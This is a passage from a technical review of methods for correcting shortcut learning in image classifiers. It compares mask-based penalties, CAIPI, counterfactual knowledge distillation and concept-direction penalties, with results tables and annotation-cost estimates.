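| Method | Digits, part marked | Digits, all marked | Clothing, part marked | Clothing, all marked |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Penalty on input gradients | 19.6 | 19.9 | 24.2 | 31.1 |
| Penalty on Grad-CAM maps | 9.5 | 18.5 | 12.4 | 20.3 |
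| Altered copies of the images | 6.7 | 20.0 | 3.4 | 29.4 |

They describe incomplete feedback as nearly as good as correct feedback, but the table supports that only for the penalty on input gradients. The Grad-CAM penalty kept between half and two thirds of its gain. Altered copies, which replace the marked pixels, lost most of their gain because the unmarked part of the square was still visible in every copy. A developer who plans to alter images therefore needs more complete marks than one who penalises gradients.

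### How many images to mark

A toy experiment by Ross and colleagues gave the first evidence that annotating a small share of the training images can be enough. Their images were five pixels square, and either of two rules could identify the class: whether the four corners matched in colour, or whether the three middle pixels of the top row all differed. An ordinary network always learned the corner rule. Penalising it for relying on the corners made it switch to the other rule, which required annotations on about 1,000 images, or 5% of the training set.

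Fifty annotated images were enough when every training batch included some of them. This is probably because random batches would contain too few. With 50 annotated images among about 20,000, a random batch of 256 contains 0.64 of them on average, and about half of all batches contain none, so the network spends long stretches learning from labels alone. When few images are annotated, it is better to spread them across the batches or increase their weight. Rao and colleagues increased the weight on Waterbirds-100, where they annotated 1% of the images and multiplied λ by 100.

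Friedrich and colleagues varied the number of masks on their decoy datasets. Penalizing input gradients overcame the shortcut with only a few dozen masks, while training on altered copies took considerably more. This is encouraging for a small budget, but the shortcut was a small square in the corner of simple greyscale images, and backgrounds vary far more from one image to the next.

#### Natural photographs

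On PASCAL VOC, Rao and colleagues compared using boxes on 1%, 10% and 100% of the training images. With boxes on 1%, or 25 images, the EPG score rose by up to 23.0 points, while F1, a classification score that accounts for both missed objects and false alarms, fell by 0.3 points. Boxing 10% of the images gave results close to boxing all of them. The images contain 2.8 objects on average, so boxing 25 of them takes about eight minutes.

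The 23-point gain comes from a B-cos network, whose design makes its attribution maps an exact summary of its calculation. Rao and colleagues got the best maps in the study by guiding these networks at the input layer. One B-cos network trained with the Energy loss on the full set of boxes reached an EPG score of 71.7 and an F1 of 79.4%, compared with 55.8 and 69.0% for an ordinary ResNet-50. For some other networks, guidance improved both scores.

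These results show that a few boxes can move attribution onto objects, but not that they can correct a shortcut. The VOC test images are the same kind of photographs as the training images, so any shortcut still works on them.

#### Waterbirds-100

Rao and colleagues tested shortcut correction on Waterbirds-100, with boxes on 48 birds in a random 1% of the training images. The table gives test accuracy overall and for the two groups missing from the training data.

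| Network | Guidance | Landbirds on water | Waterbirds on land | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| B-cos | None | 37.2% | 43.4% | 68.7% |
| B-cos | Energy, input layer | 40.4% | 56.1% | 71.2% |
| B-cos | L1, input layer | 37.0% | 51.1% | 69.5% |
| ResNet-50 | None | 39.6% | 53.7% | 70.8% |
| ResNet-50 | Energy, input layer | 42.4% | 47.9% | 71.2% |
| ResNet-50 | Energy, final layer | 56.1% | 60.7% | 78.1% |
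| ResNet-50 | L1, final layer | 57.1% | 55.4% | 77.8% |

By the usual definition, the B-cos network's worst group is landbirds on water, not the waterbirds on land that Rao and colleagues report. Both losses helped waterbirds on land, but L1 left landbirds on water 0.2 points lower, so the L1 boxes did not help the worst group.

The ordinary ResNet-50 did much better when guided at its final layer than at its input layer. Final-layer guidance raised its lowest group accuracy by about 16 points with both losses, while accuracy on waterbirds on land fell by 5.8 points when the Energy loss was applied at the input layer. The configuration that produced the best maps on VOC was therefore not the one that best corrected the shortcut on Waterbirds-100, and a developer who chose between them by EPG score would probably have picked the wrong one.

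The results also vary between runs. Each guided figure averages four runs, from two random seeds and two samples of annotated images. For the ResNet-50 guided at the final layer with the Energy loss, the spread was 7.0 points on landbirds on water and 5.5 on waterbirds on land, so a single run with only 48 boxes could easily be misleading.

The same boxes also worked for the reverse task of naming the background. Rao and colleagues treated the area outside each box as the region the network should use, and overall accuracy for the B-cos network with the Energy loss rose from 80.1% to 83.6%. A developer who changes the task may be able to reuse the boxes.

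All of these Waterbirds-100 runs used boxes on 1% of the images. The supplement adds other networks and layers, but no runs with boxes on more images. The finding that 10% is nearly as good as 100% therefore applies only to attribution maps on VOC. It is unknown whether, or by how much, boxes on more images would have raised worst-group accuracy above 56%.

Across these experiments the maps improved far more than the accuracy. Eight minutes of drawing boxes raised the EPG score by 23 points on VOC, while 48 boxes raised overall accuracy on Waterbirds-100 by 2.5 points for the same type of network. That comparison spans two datasets, but Dembinsky and colleagues measured both effects on the same networks. Their losses on attribution maps increased the share of attribution on the object by up to 14 points on average, but increased accuracy by at most 1.6 points. An annotation budget based on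 how quickly the maps improve is therefore likely to be too small if the goal is accuracy.

#### Varying the share of masks on a shortcut task

Ghitu and colleagues come closest to running the missing experiment. They varied the share of masks on two tasks with a planted shortcut, and compared the original penalty with a stricter version they call R4. The tasks were Decoy MNIST, which has handwritten digits with a telltale patch, and Decoy DERM, which has medical skin images with a coloured patch in one corner.

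The original penalty limits the network's sensitivity to the marked pixels only for the image as it stands. A slightly different patch could bring the sensitivity back. R4 instead penalises the greatest sensitivity found anywhere within a small range of changes to the marked pixels:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{R4}} = \max_{\|\xi\| \le \epsilon}\left\|m \odot \nabla_x f(x + m \odot \xi)\right\|$$

The mask *m* selects the forbidden pixels, $\xi$ is a change to them, $\epsilon$ limits the size of that change, and ⊙ means multiplication pixel by pixel. Finding the exact maximum is impractical for a large network. One variant tries random changes, another searches for a change with a large effect, and a third, Cert-R4, calculates an upper limit on the sensitivity.

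| Worst-group accuracy, full masks | No feedback | Original penalty | Cert-R4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Decoy MNIST | 22.4% | 85.4% | 94.7% |
| Decoy DERM | 48.4% | 68.3% | 78.1% |

When Ghitu and colleagues removed masks from Decoy MNIST, accuracy with the original penalty fell quickly, while Cert-R4's accuracy held until no masks were left. They conclude that R4 needs masks on only 20% of the training images. On Waterbirds, that would be 959 images, and drawing the boxes would take just under two hours. Drawing them for the 1% that Rao and colleagues used would take six minutes.

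Ghitu and colleagues reduced weight decay, a standard penalty on the size of a network's weights, in the same proportion as the number of masks, so some of the fall in accuracy may come from weaker weight decay. In an earlier version of the experiment, they left weight decay unchanged, and the share of masks made no significant difference to accuracy for any method that used weight decay.

They suggest that weight decay may have produced much of the improvement that earlier research credited to explanation losses. On Decoy DERM, the harder task, most methods did lose a little accuracy with fewer masks. A developer should tune weight decay before buying more masks, and should give the comparison model the same tuning.

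Cert-R4's accuracy dropped rapidly when Ghitu and colleagues changed the number of layers in the network, and the upper bounds it calculates become too loose to be useful in large networks. For a pretrained ResNet-18, the researchers reported results only for the other two variants. Someone correcting a large image model would therefore have to use a variant that was less resistant to missing masks.

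#### Which images to mark

If the budget covers only some of the images, the developer can choose them at random or try to pick the most useful ones. Younesian and colleagues tested this on networks that classify graphs, which are sets of points joined by links. In one task, each graph represents a handwritten digit as image patches, and the colour of certain patches reveals the digit during training. They collected corrections in ten rounds of 50, covering less than 20% of the training data.

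Three rules for choosing which graphs to annotate were compared with random selection. One picks the graphs whose predicted label is least certain, one picks those whose attribution is most evenly spread, and one picks those whose attribution is most concentrated. The last rule is based on the idea that a network that has learned a simple shortcut will have a narrow, confident explanation.

| Graphs marked | Accuracy without the shortcut, mean of four networks |
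|---|---|
| None | 20.1% |
| All | 30.0% |
| Under 20%, random | 28.0% |
| Under 20%, least certain label | 24.3% |
| Under 20%, most spread attribution | 28.7% |
| Under 20%, most concentrated attribution | 28.3% |

Less than a fifth of the marks gave most of the benefit of full annotation, although accuracy was low throughout. Younesian and colleagues conclude that active selection generally beats random sampling, but its advantage in these averages is less than one point, and choosing by uncertain labels did worse than choosing at random. Results on their other task were too noisy to show which is better, with standard deviations of around 20 points in many cases. They also found that differences between the selection rules largely disappeared with larger budgets. Random selection is a sensible default, and it needs no extra software.

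#### Marks as a substitute for images

Masks can also reduce the number of labelled images a model needs, as Tao and Shokri found with their rectangles. In the toy experiment by Ross and colleagues, penalising every pixel except the corners brought accuracy to 95% with fewer than 100 images, while training on labels alone took almost 10,000.

Penalising only the corners instead lowered accuracy until the training set was large enough. The corner rule was easier to learn, and without it the network needed more data to learn the harder rule. The same could happen in a real correction. If guidance removes the shortcut and accuracy stays low, the developer may need more images of the object rather than more marks.

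#### Correcting a model without masks

Ross and colleagues also developed a method that needs no human masks. They train a network normally, record which pixels it is most sensitive to, and then train another network while penalizing its sensitivity to those pixels. Repeating this produces several models that rely on different parts of the image. On Decoy MNIST, ordinary training gave 55% test accuracy. One repetition raised it to 96%, the same accuracy the network reached on digits without patches.

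The procedure requires no hand-drawn outlines, but it takes more computing time. The first model may have been relying on the right feature, in which case the penalty makes the next one worse. An expert must therefore compare the models' explanations and decide which model is right for the best reasons.

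## Judging explanations one example at a time

An annotator can look at a model's explanation for one example and say whether it is right, instead of outlining a region. This takes seconds and requires little or no drawing, but each method needs a way to turn the judgment into new training images or a new loss.

### Marking the faulty parts: CAIPI

Teso and Kersting (2019), in *Explanatory Interactive Machine Learning*, introduced a method called CAIPI. It starts with a few labelled examples and a large pool of unlabelled ones, and repeats these steps:

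1. The program selects an example from the pool, typically one whose label the model finds uncertain.
2. It shows the annotator the example, the predicted label and an explanation. Teso and Kersting used LIME, which divides the input into parts, such as patches of an image or words in a text, and picks out the few that contributed most to the prediction.
3. If the label is wrong, the annotator corrects it. If the label is right but the explanation is wrong, the annotator marks the parts that should not have counted.
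4. For each marked part, the program makes *c* copies of the example with the same label. In each copy it replaces the marked part with random content, an alternative value, or the same part of another example from that class.
5. The copies join the training set, and the program retrains the model.

The effect of the copies is easiest to see in a linear classifier, which scores an example as *w*·*φ*(*x*) + *b*, where *φ*(*x*) lists its features and *w* their weights. Suppose two copies differ only in the shade of a telltale square. If the classifier has to give both the same score, then

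$$w\cdot\left(\varphi(\bar{x}_1)-\varphi(\bar{x}_2)\right)=0$$

The copies differ only in the shade, so the weight on the shade must be zero. In practice, training only pushes the weight toward zero, because the equality holds only for copies that lie exactly on the classifier's margin.

Teso and Kersting tested the copies on Fashion-MNIST images with a small square in one corner. The square's shade indicated the class in the training set but was random in the test set.

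| Correction | Training accuracy | Test accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| None | 97.8% | 48.2% |
| 1 copy per training image | 93.8% | 82.1% |
| 3 copies per training image | 92.2% | 85.1% |
| 5 copies per training image | 92.4% | 85.8% |
| Penalty on input gradients instead | 89.8% | 85.3% |

The first copy brought most of the gain. Extra copies take no annotation time, because the program makes them all from the same mark. But every row except the first requires a correction for each of the 60,000 training images. At about four seconds to judge an explanation and 2.4 to click on the faulty part, that would take 107 hours. This is about as long per image as drawing a box, which takes seven seconds. A box can also be reused with any model because it describes the image, while a verdict on one model's explanation may have to be redone for the next model.

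Teso and Kersting gave these corrections using a simulated annotator that found every irrelevant part and never made a mistake. They also surveyed 17 students, who watched a model learn to classify nine-pixel images. The students saw the same predictions in three sessions, but the explanations differed. Six students believed the model had learned the correct rule when they saw no explanations, eleven when the explanations eventually highlighted the right pixels, and two when they never did. People can evidently spot a wrong explanation when they know the rule and the image is tiny, which is much easier than judging a heatmap of an X-ray.

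*IMIL* (2024) gave a similar task to three radiology residents at Stanford. For each medical image, they looked at the model's prediction and heatmap and selected one region on a grid that the model should have used. The task took each resident less than 30 minutes, so it can fit into a clinician's day.

Corrections also work only if the model can represent the intended rule. Teso and Kersting trained two linear classifiers on Ross and colleagues' toy images, which have two possible rules. The corrections hardly changed the classifier that spreads its weight over many features, but the one that pushes most weights to zero moved clearly towards whichever rule the corrections favoured.

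### CAIPI on photographs of men and women

In *Explanatory Interactive Machine Learning for Bias Mitigation in Visual Gender Classification*, Satriani, Slijepčević and colleagues (2026) tested CAIPI on ordinary photographs with no planted shortcut. They took 1,830 COCO images of one person each, half labelled male and half female, and treated everything outside the person as irrelevant. In each round they corrected five images, choosing ones the model had classified either with uncertainty or correctly with over 90% confidence. They altered the background in copies of these images, for instance by inverting or shifting its colours.

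They compared CAIPI with the right-for-the-right-reasons loss and with a hybrid that applies the loss while training on the altered copies. The loss used explanations from Grad-CAM or from bounded logit attention (BLA), a module inside the network that learns which features to pass on. The table shows 7 of their 22 settings. Overlap is the Dice score between the explanation and the person.

| Method | Images chosen | Copies | Overlap | Accuracy |
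|---|---|---|---|---|
| No correction | – | – | 0.316 | 74.6% |
| CAIPI | Uncertain | 1 | 0.343 | 75.4% |
| CAIPI | Uncertain | 5 | 0.229 | 71.2% |
| CAIPI | Confident | 1 | 0.381 | 72.9% |
| CAIPI | Confident | 5 | 0.502 | 66.1% |
| Loss, BLA | Confident | – | 0.356 | 72.4% |
| Hybrid, Grad-CAM | Confident | 1 | 0.487 | 73.3% |
| Hybrid, BLA | Confident | 1 | 0.463 | 74.9% |

The explanations usually moved towards the person, but accuracy fell in 20 of the 22 settings. The largest gain in accuracy, 0.8 points, is about two of the 257 test images. The test and training photographs came from the same collection, so the background was probably still informative. The lower accuracy may therefore mean that the network stopped using a cue that still worked, or that training on distorted copies made the network worse. Test images without the shortcut would be needed to tell which.

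Satriani and colleagues also report that the errors became fairer. With CAIPI on confident images and five copies, women's share of the misclassified people fell from 53.8% to 52.0%. However, the network made more errors on both groups. Per 100 test images, the number of misclassified women rose from 13.7 to 17.6 and the number of misclassified men from 11.7 to 16.3.

They conclude that correcting confident predictions is more useful than correcting uncertain ones. This makes sense for finding wrong-reason cases, which are correct predictions by definition. The conclusion held for the hybrid and the loss, but with CAIPI the uncertain images gave higher accuracy at every number of copies. A developer could reasonably correct a mix of confident and uncertain predictions.

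The feedback again came from existing masks, so the study doesn't show how well a quick verdict would work. The masks also cover the whole person, including clothes, so a network that guesses from a skirt or a tie would incur no penalty.

### One good and one bad explanation

Hagos, Curran and Mac Namee (2023) used the fewest annotations in this literature, only two, in *Learning from Exemplary Explanations*. They trained a network on 3,200 chest X-rays in four classes: Covid, viral pneumonia, lung opacity and normal. Many of the images contain text, timestamps or other marks that could serve as shortcuts. They then picked one good and one bad explanation and retrained the network to make its explanations more like the good one.

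They multiply each X-ray by its Grad-CAM map, which leaves the highlighted parts visible and darkens the rest. For each training image they measure the distance of this product from the good example, $d_{\text{good}}$, and from the bad one, $d_{\text{bad}}$. The loss is

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{expl}}=\sum_i \max\left(d_{\text{good},i}-d_{\text{bad},i}+1,\;0\right)$$

An image adds nothing to the loss once it is at least one unit closer to the good example than to the bad one. If it is 5.0 units from the good example and 5.4 from the bad one, it adds 0.6.

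The explanations improved slightly. Activation recall, the share of the relevant region that the map highlights, rose from 0.685 to 0.705. But accuracy fell from 95.0% to 91.0%, or about 32 more errors on 800 test images. The score for Covid fell from 92.5% to 85.5%, while the score for normal X-rays rose from 93.0% to 95.5%.

On the available evidence, the gain in activation recall does not justify the loss of accuracy. A map that highlights more of the image can score higher on activation recall, since the measure ignores attribution outside the relevant region. Hagos and colleagues suggest that the network may have lost accuracy because it had been exploiting shortcuts, or because their two examples harmed it. The second explanation seems at least as likely. The distances compare whole X-rays, so they depend on the patients' anatomy as well as on which regions the network used.

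The count of two marks also understates the work involved. Hagos and colleagues found the best and worst explanations by scoring the maps against radiologists' masks. Someone without masks would have to look through many explanations to find a suitable pair.

### Shortcuts that cannot be outlined

All the methods so far depend on an explanation that points to a place in the image. *Towards Fixing Clever-Hans Predictors with Counterfactual Knowledge Distillation* (Bender, Anders and colleagues, 2023) describes a shortcut that isn't tied to a particular place. Toxicologists test chemicals by counting follicles, the structures that hold egg cells, in slices of rat ovary. They have to distinguish primordial follicles, which have a single layer of granulosa cells around the egg, from growing follicles, which have more than one layer. Growing follicles are also larger on average, so a network can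 score well by using size alone.

A later version of the dataset shows how well this works:

| | Small | Large |
|---|---|---|
| Primordial | 776 | 155 |
| Growing | 117 | 459 |

A rule that used only size would label 1,235 of the 1,507 follicles (82%) correctly. Its average accuracy across the four groups would be 50%.

An annotator can't mark this fault with an outline. A follicle's size and its cell layers occupy the same pixels, so by marking the follicle as relevant or irrelevant, the annotator can only allow or forbid both together. Heatmaps didn't reveal the fault either. Bender and colleagues found that the maps didn't show the network using the cell layers, but also didn't show what it used instead.

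They then trained a classifier on cut-out follicles and generated counterfactual images for it. The generator enlarged a primordial follicle to turn it into a growing one, and the fault was obvious from the pair of images.

Other shortcuts share this property. A change in brightness or colour covers the whole image, and so does the staining of a tissue sample, which varies between hospitals. Even a copyright tag in a corner can be ambiguous if its opacity predicts the class, because a map that highlights the corner doesn't show whether the network responded to a solid tag or a nearly transparent one.

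Once a developer knows about a shortcut like this, a simple change to the training images, such as resizing the follicles at random, may be enough. Counterfactual images are most valuable before anyone knows what the shortcut is.

### Judging counterfactual images

Counterfactual knowledge distillation (CFKD) turns such image pairs into training data. Bender, Delzer and colleagues (2025), in *Mitigating Clever Hans Strategies in Image Classifiers through Generating Counterexamples*, give the fullest account of it. The procedure needs a trained classifier, a generator of counterfactual images, and a "teacher", which is whoever or whatever gives the verdicts. For a small primordial follicle it works as follows:

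1. The program chooses the other class, "growing", as the target.
2. The generator alters the image until the classifier predicts "growing". A generative model keeps the result realistic. Without one, the search tends to find changes to the pixels that flip the prediction but that nobody can see.
3. The teacher compares the two images and decides whether the feature that defines the class has changed. Extra cell layers would make this a true counterfactual. If the follicle has only grown larger, it is a false one.
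4. A false counterfactual joins the training set with the original label. Here that adds a large follicle labelled "primordial", a combination that is scarce in the data.
5. The program retrains the classifier and can then start another pass.

The teacher needs to know what makes a follicle primordial, but doesn't need to know about the shortcut. The 2023 version also added true counterfactuals under their new label, but later versions discard them. *Reproducibility study on how to find Spurious Correlations, Shortcut Learning, Clever Hans* (2026) explains that these counterfactuals typically fall into groups that already have plenty of images, so adding them would increase the imbalance.

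Bender and colleagues tested CFKD on five tasks. The first four each used 1,000 images and a strong shortcut (a correlation setting of 0.96 out of 1). The table shows average group accuracy, which is the mean accuracy over the four combinations of class and shortcut. The column for other methods shows the best of five alternatives.

| Task | Shortcut | Uncorrected | Best other method | CFKD |
|---|---|---|---|---|
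| Square: brightness of a square | Brightness of the background | 51.1% | 78.6% | 94.5% |
| CelebA: smiling | Copyright tag | 51.3% | 68.7% | 79.6% |
| CelebA: blond hair | Sex | 72.7% | 77.5% | 79.1% |
| Camelyon17: tumour tissue | Hospital | 55.3% | 81.3% | 78.7% |
| Follicles: growth stage | Size | 65.9% | 79.8% | 83.9% |

CFKD came first on every task except Camelyon17. Its lead was only 1.6 points on blond hair and 4.1 on Follicles. It also worked when the shortcut matched the label in every training example, as in Waterbirds-100, because the generator can produce the missing combinations.

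Average group accuracy is a more lenient measure than worst-group accuracy, so these figures are not comparable with the Waterbirds results. An average of 78.7% on Camelyon17 could include one group that scores far lower.

The gains seem to depend on the verdicts. When Bender and colleagues used the same generative model to alter training images at random, accuracy rose to 54.9% on Square and 63.1% on smiling, and stayed the same on the other three tasks.

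The results also depend on the model that generates the counterfactual images. With three older generators in place of the one Bender and colleagues chose, accuracy on Camelyon17 was 48.4%, 50.8% and 55.3%, no better than the uncorrected network. A developer should look at a sample of the images before paying anyone to judge them.

#### Who gives the verdicts

Bender and colleagues compared four teachers on Square, with a weaker shortcut (a correlation setting of 0.6) and one pass of CFKD:

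- A person saw each pair of images and chose to keep or discard the counterfactual.
- An oracle, a second network trained on data without the shortcut, classified the counterfactual. If it disagreed with the classifier under correction, the image joined the training set.
- A mask-based teacher checked whether more of the change fell inside or outside the region that defines the class.
- A random teacher kept or discarded images with equal probability.

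The oracle improved the model most, and the person and the mask-based teacher also improved it. The random teacher reduced the model's performance to chance, which shows that careless verdicts can be worse than no verdicts.

Most of the results in the table above came from the oracle, which no developer would have in practice. Bender and colleagues acknowledge in the 2023 paper that anyone with enough unbiased data to train an oracle should train the model on that data instead. The oracle's privileged information also weakens their later argument that CFKD was at a disadvantage because the other methods received perfect group labels. The mask-based teacher still requires someone to draw masks, and it can't judge a change in size or colour.

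Evidence from human teachers is limited. The 2025 paper tested a human teacher only on Square, where the task is to see whether a square or its background has changed brightness. The 2023 paper used one on follicles, for three passes of 100 counterfactuals. Afterwards the generator changed the cell layers instead of the follicle's size, but there was no unbiased test set to measure accuracy. On CelebA portraits with a brightness shortcut, a human teacher performed about as well as the oracle, but in some of these pairs the change was hard to see, which makes a person's verdicts on them less reliable.

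#### Choosing a model by feedback accuracy

After several passes, the developer has several models to choose from. Validation accuracy is a poor guide if the validation images contain the shortcut. CFKD uses feedback accuracy instead:

$$\text{feedback accuracy}=\frac{\text{validation counterfactuals the teacher accepts}}{\text{validation counterfactuals the teacher judges}}$$

If the teacher accepts 150 of 200 counterfactuals as true, the score is 75%. A high score means the generator usually has to change the real feature to change the prediction.

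In the 2023 paper, Bender and colleagues tracked feedback accuracy and validation accuracy on CelebA with a perfect brightness shortcut. Feedback accuracy rose along with accuracy on shortcut-free test images, while validation accuracy fell. On images of colorectal tissue, feedback accuracy peaked at the same pass as test accuracy, but validation accuracy did not.

This makes it useful to a developer who has no shortcut-free images, but it isn't an independent check, because the teacher who supplied the corrections also judges the result. A teacher who consistently overlooks a shortcut will approve a model that still uses it. Small samples also make the score imprecise. With 200 verdicts and a score of 75%, the 95% margin of error is about six percentage points either way.

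#### The number of verdicts

CFKD needs one verdict per training image per pass, so 1,000 images take 67 minutes at four seconds each. Drawing boxes on the same images would take just under two hours. The 2023 experiments on CelebA used 500 images per pass and up to five passes, or twelve for the strongest shortcut. At four seconds per verdict, a person would have needed up to about three hours for 2,500 verdicts, or seven hours for the 6,000 with the strongest shortcut, and feedback accuracy would have added to that time.

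Generating the images can take longer than judging them. In *Towards Fast and Disentangled Counterfactuals for Visual Foundation Models*, Bender, Kunz and colleagues (2026) measured the generator from the 2025 paper at about 0.02 images per second on one A100, a data-centre graphics processor. At that speed, 1,000 counterfactuals take about 14 hours. Their new generator produces 14.3 images per second on CelebA, so 1,000 take just over a minute. Someone still has to train a generative model if no suitable one exists.

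The new generator also reduces the number of verdicts the teacher has to give. It makes each counterfactual by moving the image's representation along one direction, such as the one for hair colour. The teacher can look at a collage of before-and-after pairs for that direction and give a single verdict on all of them. With two directions and 500 counterfactuals for each, two verdicts replace 1,000.

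Bender and colleagues measured how much of the gap between the uncorrected model's average group accuracy and 100% each correction closed. On Square, one verdict per direction closed 80.1% of the gap, compared with 79.2% for an oracle that judged every image. On CelebA, where the task was to recognise blond hair, one verdict per direction closed only 20.9%, compared with 32.7% for the oracle. The directions were less cleanly separated on CelebA, so a single verdict wrongly accepted or rejected many images.

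## Marking a concept once for the whole dataset

If some photographs in a skin-cancer dataset contain a ruler, an annotator using masks has to mark the ruler separately in every photograph that will carry feedback. A concept direction removes this repetition. The annotator only has to label which images in a small sample contain a ruler, and the developer uses those labels to find a vector *v* that represents "ruler" in the network's activations *h*. A program can then compute the score *v*·*h* for any image and measure how strongly the network's output depends on that score.

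### Two ways to fit the direction

Rulers, band-aids and timestamps are artifacts, which are features unrelated to the task that a model can use as shortcuts. Researchers usually fit a direction for an artifact by training a linear classifier, most often a support vector machine (SVM), on activations from one layer to separate images with the artifact from images without it. The classifier's weights are the direction.

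Pahde, Dreyer and colleagues (2022), in *Navigating Neural Space*, argue that this is the wrong target. The weights show which combination of activations best tells the two sets apart, whereas someone removing a shortcut needs to know how the activations change when the artifact appears. They use the difference pattern instead, which for yes/no labels is one mean minus the other:

$$v \propto \bar{h}_{\text{with}} - \bar{h}_{\text{without}}$$

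The two directions differ when the images also vary for unrelated reasons, such as lighting. A classifier can cancel that variation by giving weight to activations that respond to lighting but not to the artifact. This separates the two sets better but turns the vector away from the artifact. Lighting averages out of the difference pattern as long as it is similar in both sets.

The divergence can be large. In *From Hope to Safety*, Dreyer, Pahde and colleagues (2023) added artifacts to images and compared the resulting change in activations with directions fitted in different ways. On a standard image network, the difference pattern had a cosine similarity above 0.9 with the average change (1 is a perfect match), while directions from SVMs and other regression methods stayed below 0.6. Heatmaps for all the directions highlighted the artifact about equally well on these images, so a convincing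 heatmap doesn't show that the direction is accurate.

The methods agree in some settings. In *FastCAV*, Schmalwasser, Penzel and colleagues (2025) show that the difference of means matches a standard linear classifier if unrelated variation is equally large in every direction. In their tests on large image networks, the difference of means had an average cosine similarity of 0.8 to 0.9 with SVM directions. They used only 120 images per fit, while the layers they tested averaged at least 140,000 dimensions in every network. With so few images and so many dimensions, an SVM's boundary depends on a large share of the images, so its weights resemble a difference of averages. On a ResNet-50, the difference of means took about one second per direction to compute, compared with more than two minutes for the SVM.

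### A penalty that needs no masks

Dreyer and colleagues correct the network by adding this explanation loss during further training:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{expl}} = \left(\nabla_h f(h)\cdot v\right)^2$$

Here *f* is the part of the network after the layer where the developer fitted *v*. The expression in brackets measures how much the output would change if the activations moved slightly in the direction of the artifact. Training pushes this sensitivity towards zero on every image, whether or not it contains the artifact. The formula includes no mask, and the developer needs artifact labels only to fit *v*. The earlier layers have to stay frozen, because *v* would stop representing the artifact if they changed.

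The penalty can also apply to a single class, which helps when a feature is a shortcut for one class and useful for another. Because it doesn't depend on location, it can correct shortcuts that nobody could outline. Dreyer and colleagues tested it on X-rays with raised brightness and on photographs with a barely visible message hidden in the least significant bits of the pixels.

### A two-dimensional example

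Suppose a layer has only two activations. Brighter lighting raises both equally, and a ruler adds 2 to the first. Three photographs without a ruler, from dark to bright, have activations (0, 0), (2, 2) and (4, 4). With a ruler, they have (2, 0), (4, 2) and (6, 4).

The means are (2, 2) without the ruler and (4, 2) with it. Their difference is (2, 0), which is exactly the effect of adding a ruler. Scaled to length one, it becomes (1, 0).

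An SVM finds a different direction. The first activation minus the second is 0 for every photograph without a ruler and 2 for every photograph with one, whatever the lighting. The SVM's direction is therefore (1, −1), or about (0.71, −0.71) when scaled to length one, which is 45 degrees away from the ruler's effect.

The table shows the penalty for three possible networks, whose outputs are simple sums of the activations.

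| Output | Change when a ruler appears | Penalty, difference direction | Penalty, SVM direction |
|---|---|---|---|
| First activation plus second | 2 | 1 | 0 |
| First activation only | 2 | 1 | 0.5 |
| Second activation only | 0 | 0 | 0.5 |

The SVM direction does not penalise the first network, which relies on the ruler, but penalises the third, which does not use it. The difference direction gives the correct result for all three.

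The SVM direction is still better for finding rulers. Its scores separate the two sets perfectly, while the first activation alone is 0, 2 or 4 without a ruler and 2, 4 or 6 with one, so the sets overlap at 2 and 4. Pahde and colleagues found the same trade-off in real networks, so a developer may want to fit both directions, using the SVM direction to find images with the artifact and the difference direction to correct the network.

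### Results of the penalty

Pahde and colleagues tested the penalty with each of the two directions. They added brightness changes to hand X-rays and timestamps to skin photographs, and also tried to correct for band-aids already in the skin photographs. The table shows accuracy on test images that all have the artifact. The networks in the "No penalty" column were trained further without the penalty.

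| Network and artifact | No penalty | SVM direction | Difference direction |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-18, brightness | 48% | 73% | 67% |
| ResNet-18, timestamp | 54% | 59% | 73% |
| ResNet-18, band-aid | 79% | 79% | 79% |
| EfficientNet-B0, brightness | 46% | 50% | 61% |
| EfficientNet-B0, timestamp | 55% | 54% | 61% |
| EfficientNet-B0, band-aid | 82% | 82% | 79% |

The difference direction did better in three of the four tests with planted artifacts. It did not help with band-aids, which these networks barely relied on. With the difference direction, the ResNet-18 gained 19 points on images with timestamps but lost 8 points on clean images, falling from 84% to 76%. With the SVM direction, it lost only 2 points on clean images. The evidence that the difference direction represents the artifact more accurately is therefore stronger than the evidence that it produces a better model overall.

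### How many examples a direction needs

The images that contain the artifact take much more work to collect than the comparison images. Someone has to find them, whereas a program can draw the comparison images at random from the training set.

In *On the Variability of Concept Activation Vectors*, Wenkmann and Garreau (2026) kept the concept images fixed and measured how much the direction changed when they drew a new set of *N* random examples, which take little effort to collect. The variance fell roughly as 1/*N*, so doubling the number of random examples about halves it. They proved this under mild assumptions and confirmed it on images, text and tabular data, with *N* between 10 and 300.

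How closely the variance follows this rule depends on the fitting method. Wenkmann and Garreau's fitted curves imply that, in one layer of a ResNet-50, increasing the number of random examples from 10 to 300 cut the variance 21-fold for the difference of means, 7-fold for logistic regression and only 1.6-fold for an SVM-style classifier. For correcting shortcuts, they recommend the difference of means with as many random examples as computing resources allow.

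Some random images may contain the artifact too. If a share *p* of them do, and they resemble the collected artifact images, the difference keeps its direction but shrinks to (1 − *p*) times the length it would have with clean images. The random images therefore don't need checking when the artifact is rare. But if 95% of them contain it, the difference shrinks to a twentieth of its length, and random noise can obscure it.

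More random images cannot make up for too few artifact images. If *n* is the number of artifact images and both sets are random samples, the variance of the difference of means is

$$\text{variance} = \frac{s_{\text{with}}^2}{n} + \frac{s_{\text{random}}^2}{N}$$

where each $s^2$ is the total variance of the activations within that set. Suppose both are 1. With 20 images of each kind, the variance is 0.10. Raising the random images to 2,000 lowers it to 0.0505, and no further increase can bring it below 0.05. Doubling the artifact images to 40 then brings it down to 0.0255. The 1/*N* result therefore says little about how much a person has to label.

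Two experiments varied the number of concept images. Schmalwasser and colleagues increased the concept and random images together. In three networks, the concept directions reliably separated the two sets once each had about 60 images, so they recommend at least 60 per concept. *Example-Based Concept Analysis Framework for Deep Weather Forecast Models* (2025) compared 10, 20 and 50 examples per concept and found no trend in the concepts' apparent importance. Its researchers chose a minimum of 20, partly because 63 of their concepts had 20 examples and only 43 had 50.

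Neither experiment tested whether the direction could correct a shortcut. The 60-image recommendation is based on how well the direction detects a concept, and the ruler example shows that a direction can do this well and still point the wrong way. Sixty images is a reasonable starting point, but a developer should also fit the direction on two separate halves of the artifact images and collect more images if the two directions differ much.

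Finding 60 images that contain an artifact can take longer than labelling them. If the artifact appears in 1% of the images, a person would have to check about 6,000 at random, which takes 100 minutes at one second each.

### Ranking images to find more examples

A rough direction can speed up the search for the images needed to improve it. Pahde, Wiegand and colleagues (2025), in *Ensuring Medical AI Safety*, describe the following loop:

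1. The developer starts with a few images known to contain the artifact.
2. A program fits a direction that separates them from the other images.
3. It scores every image not yet marked as containing the artifact and ranks them from highest to lowest.
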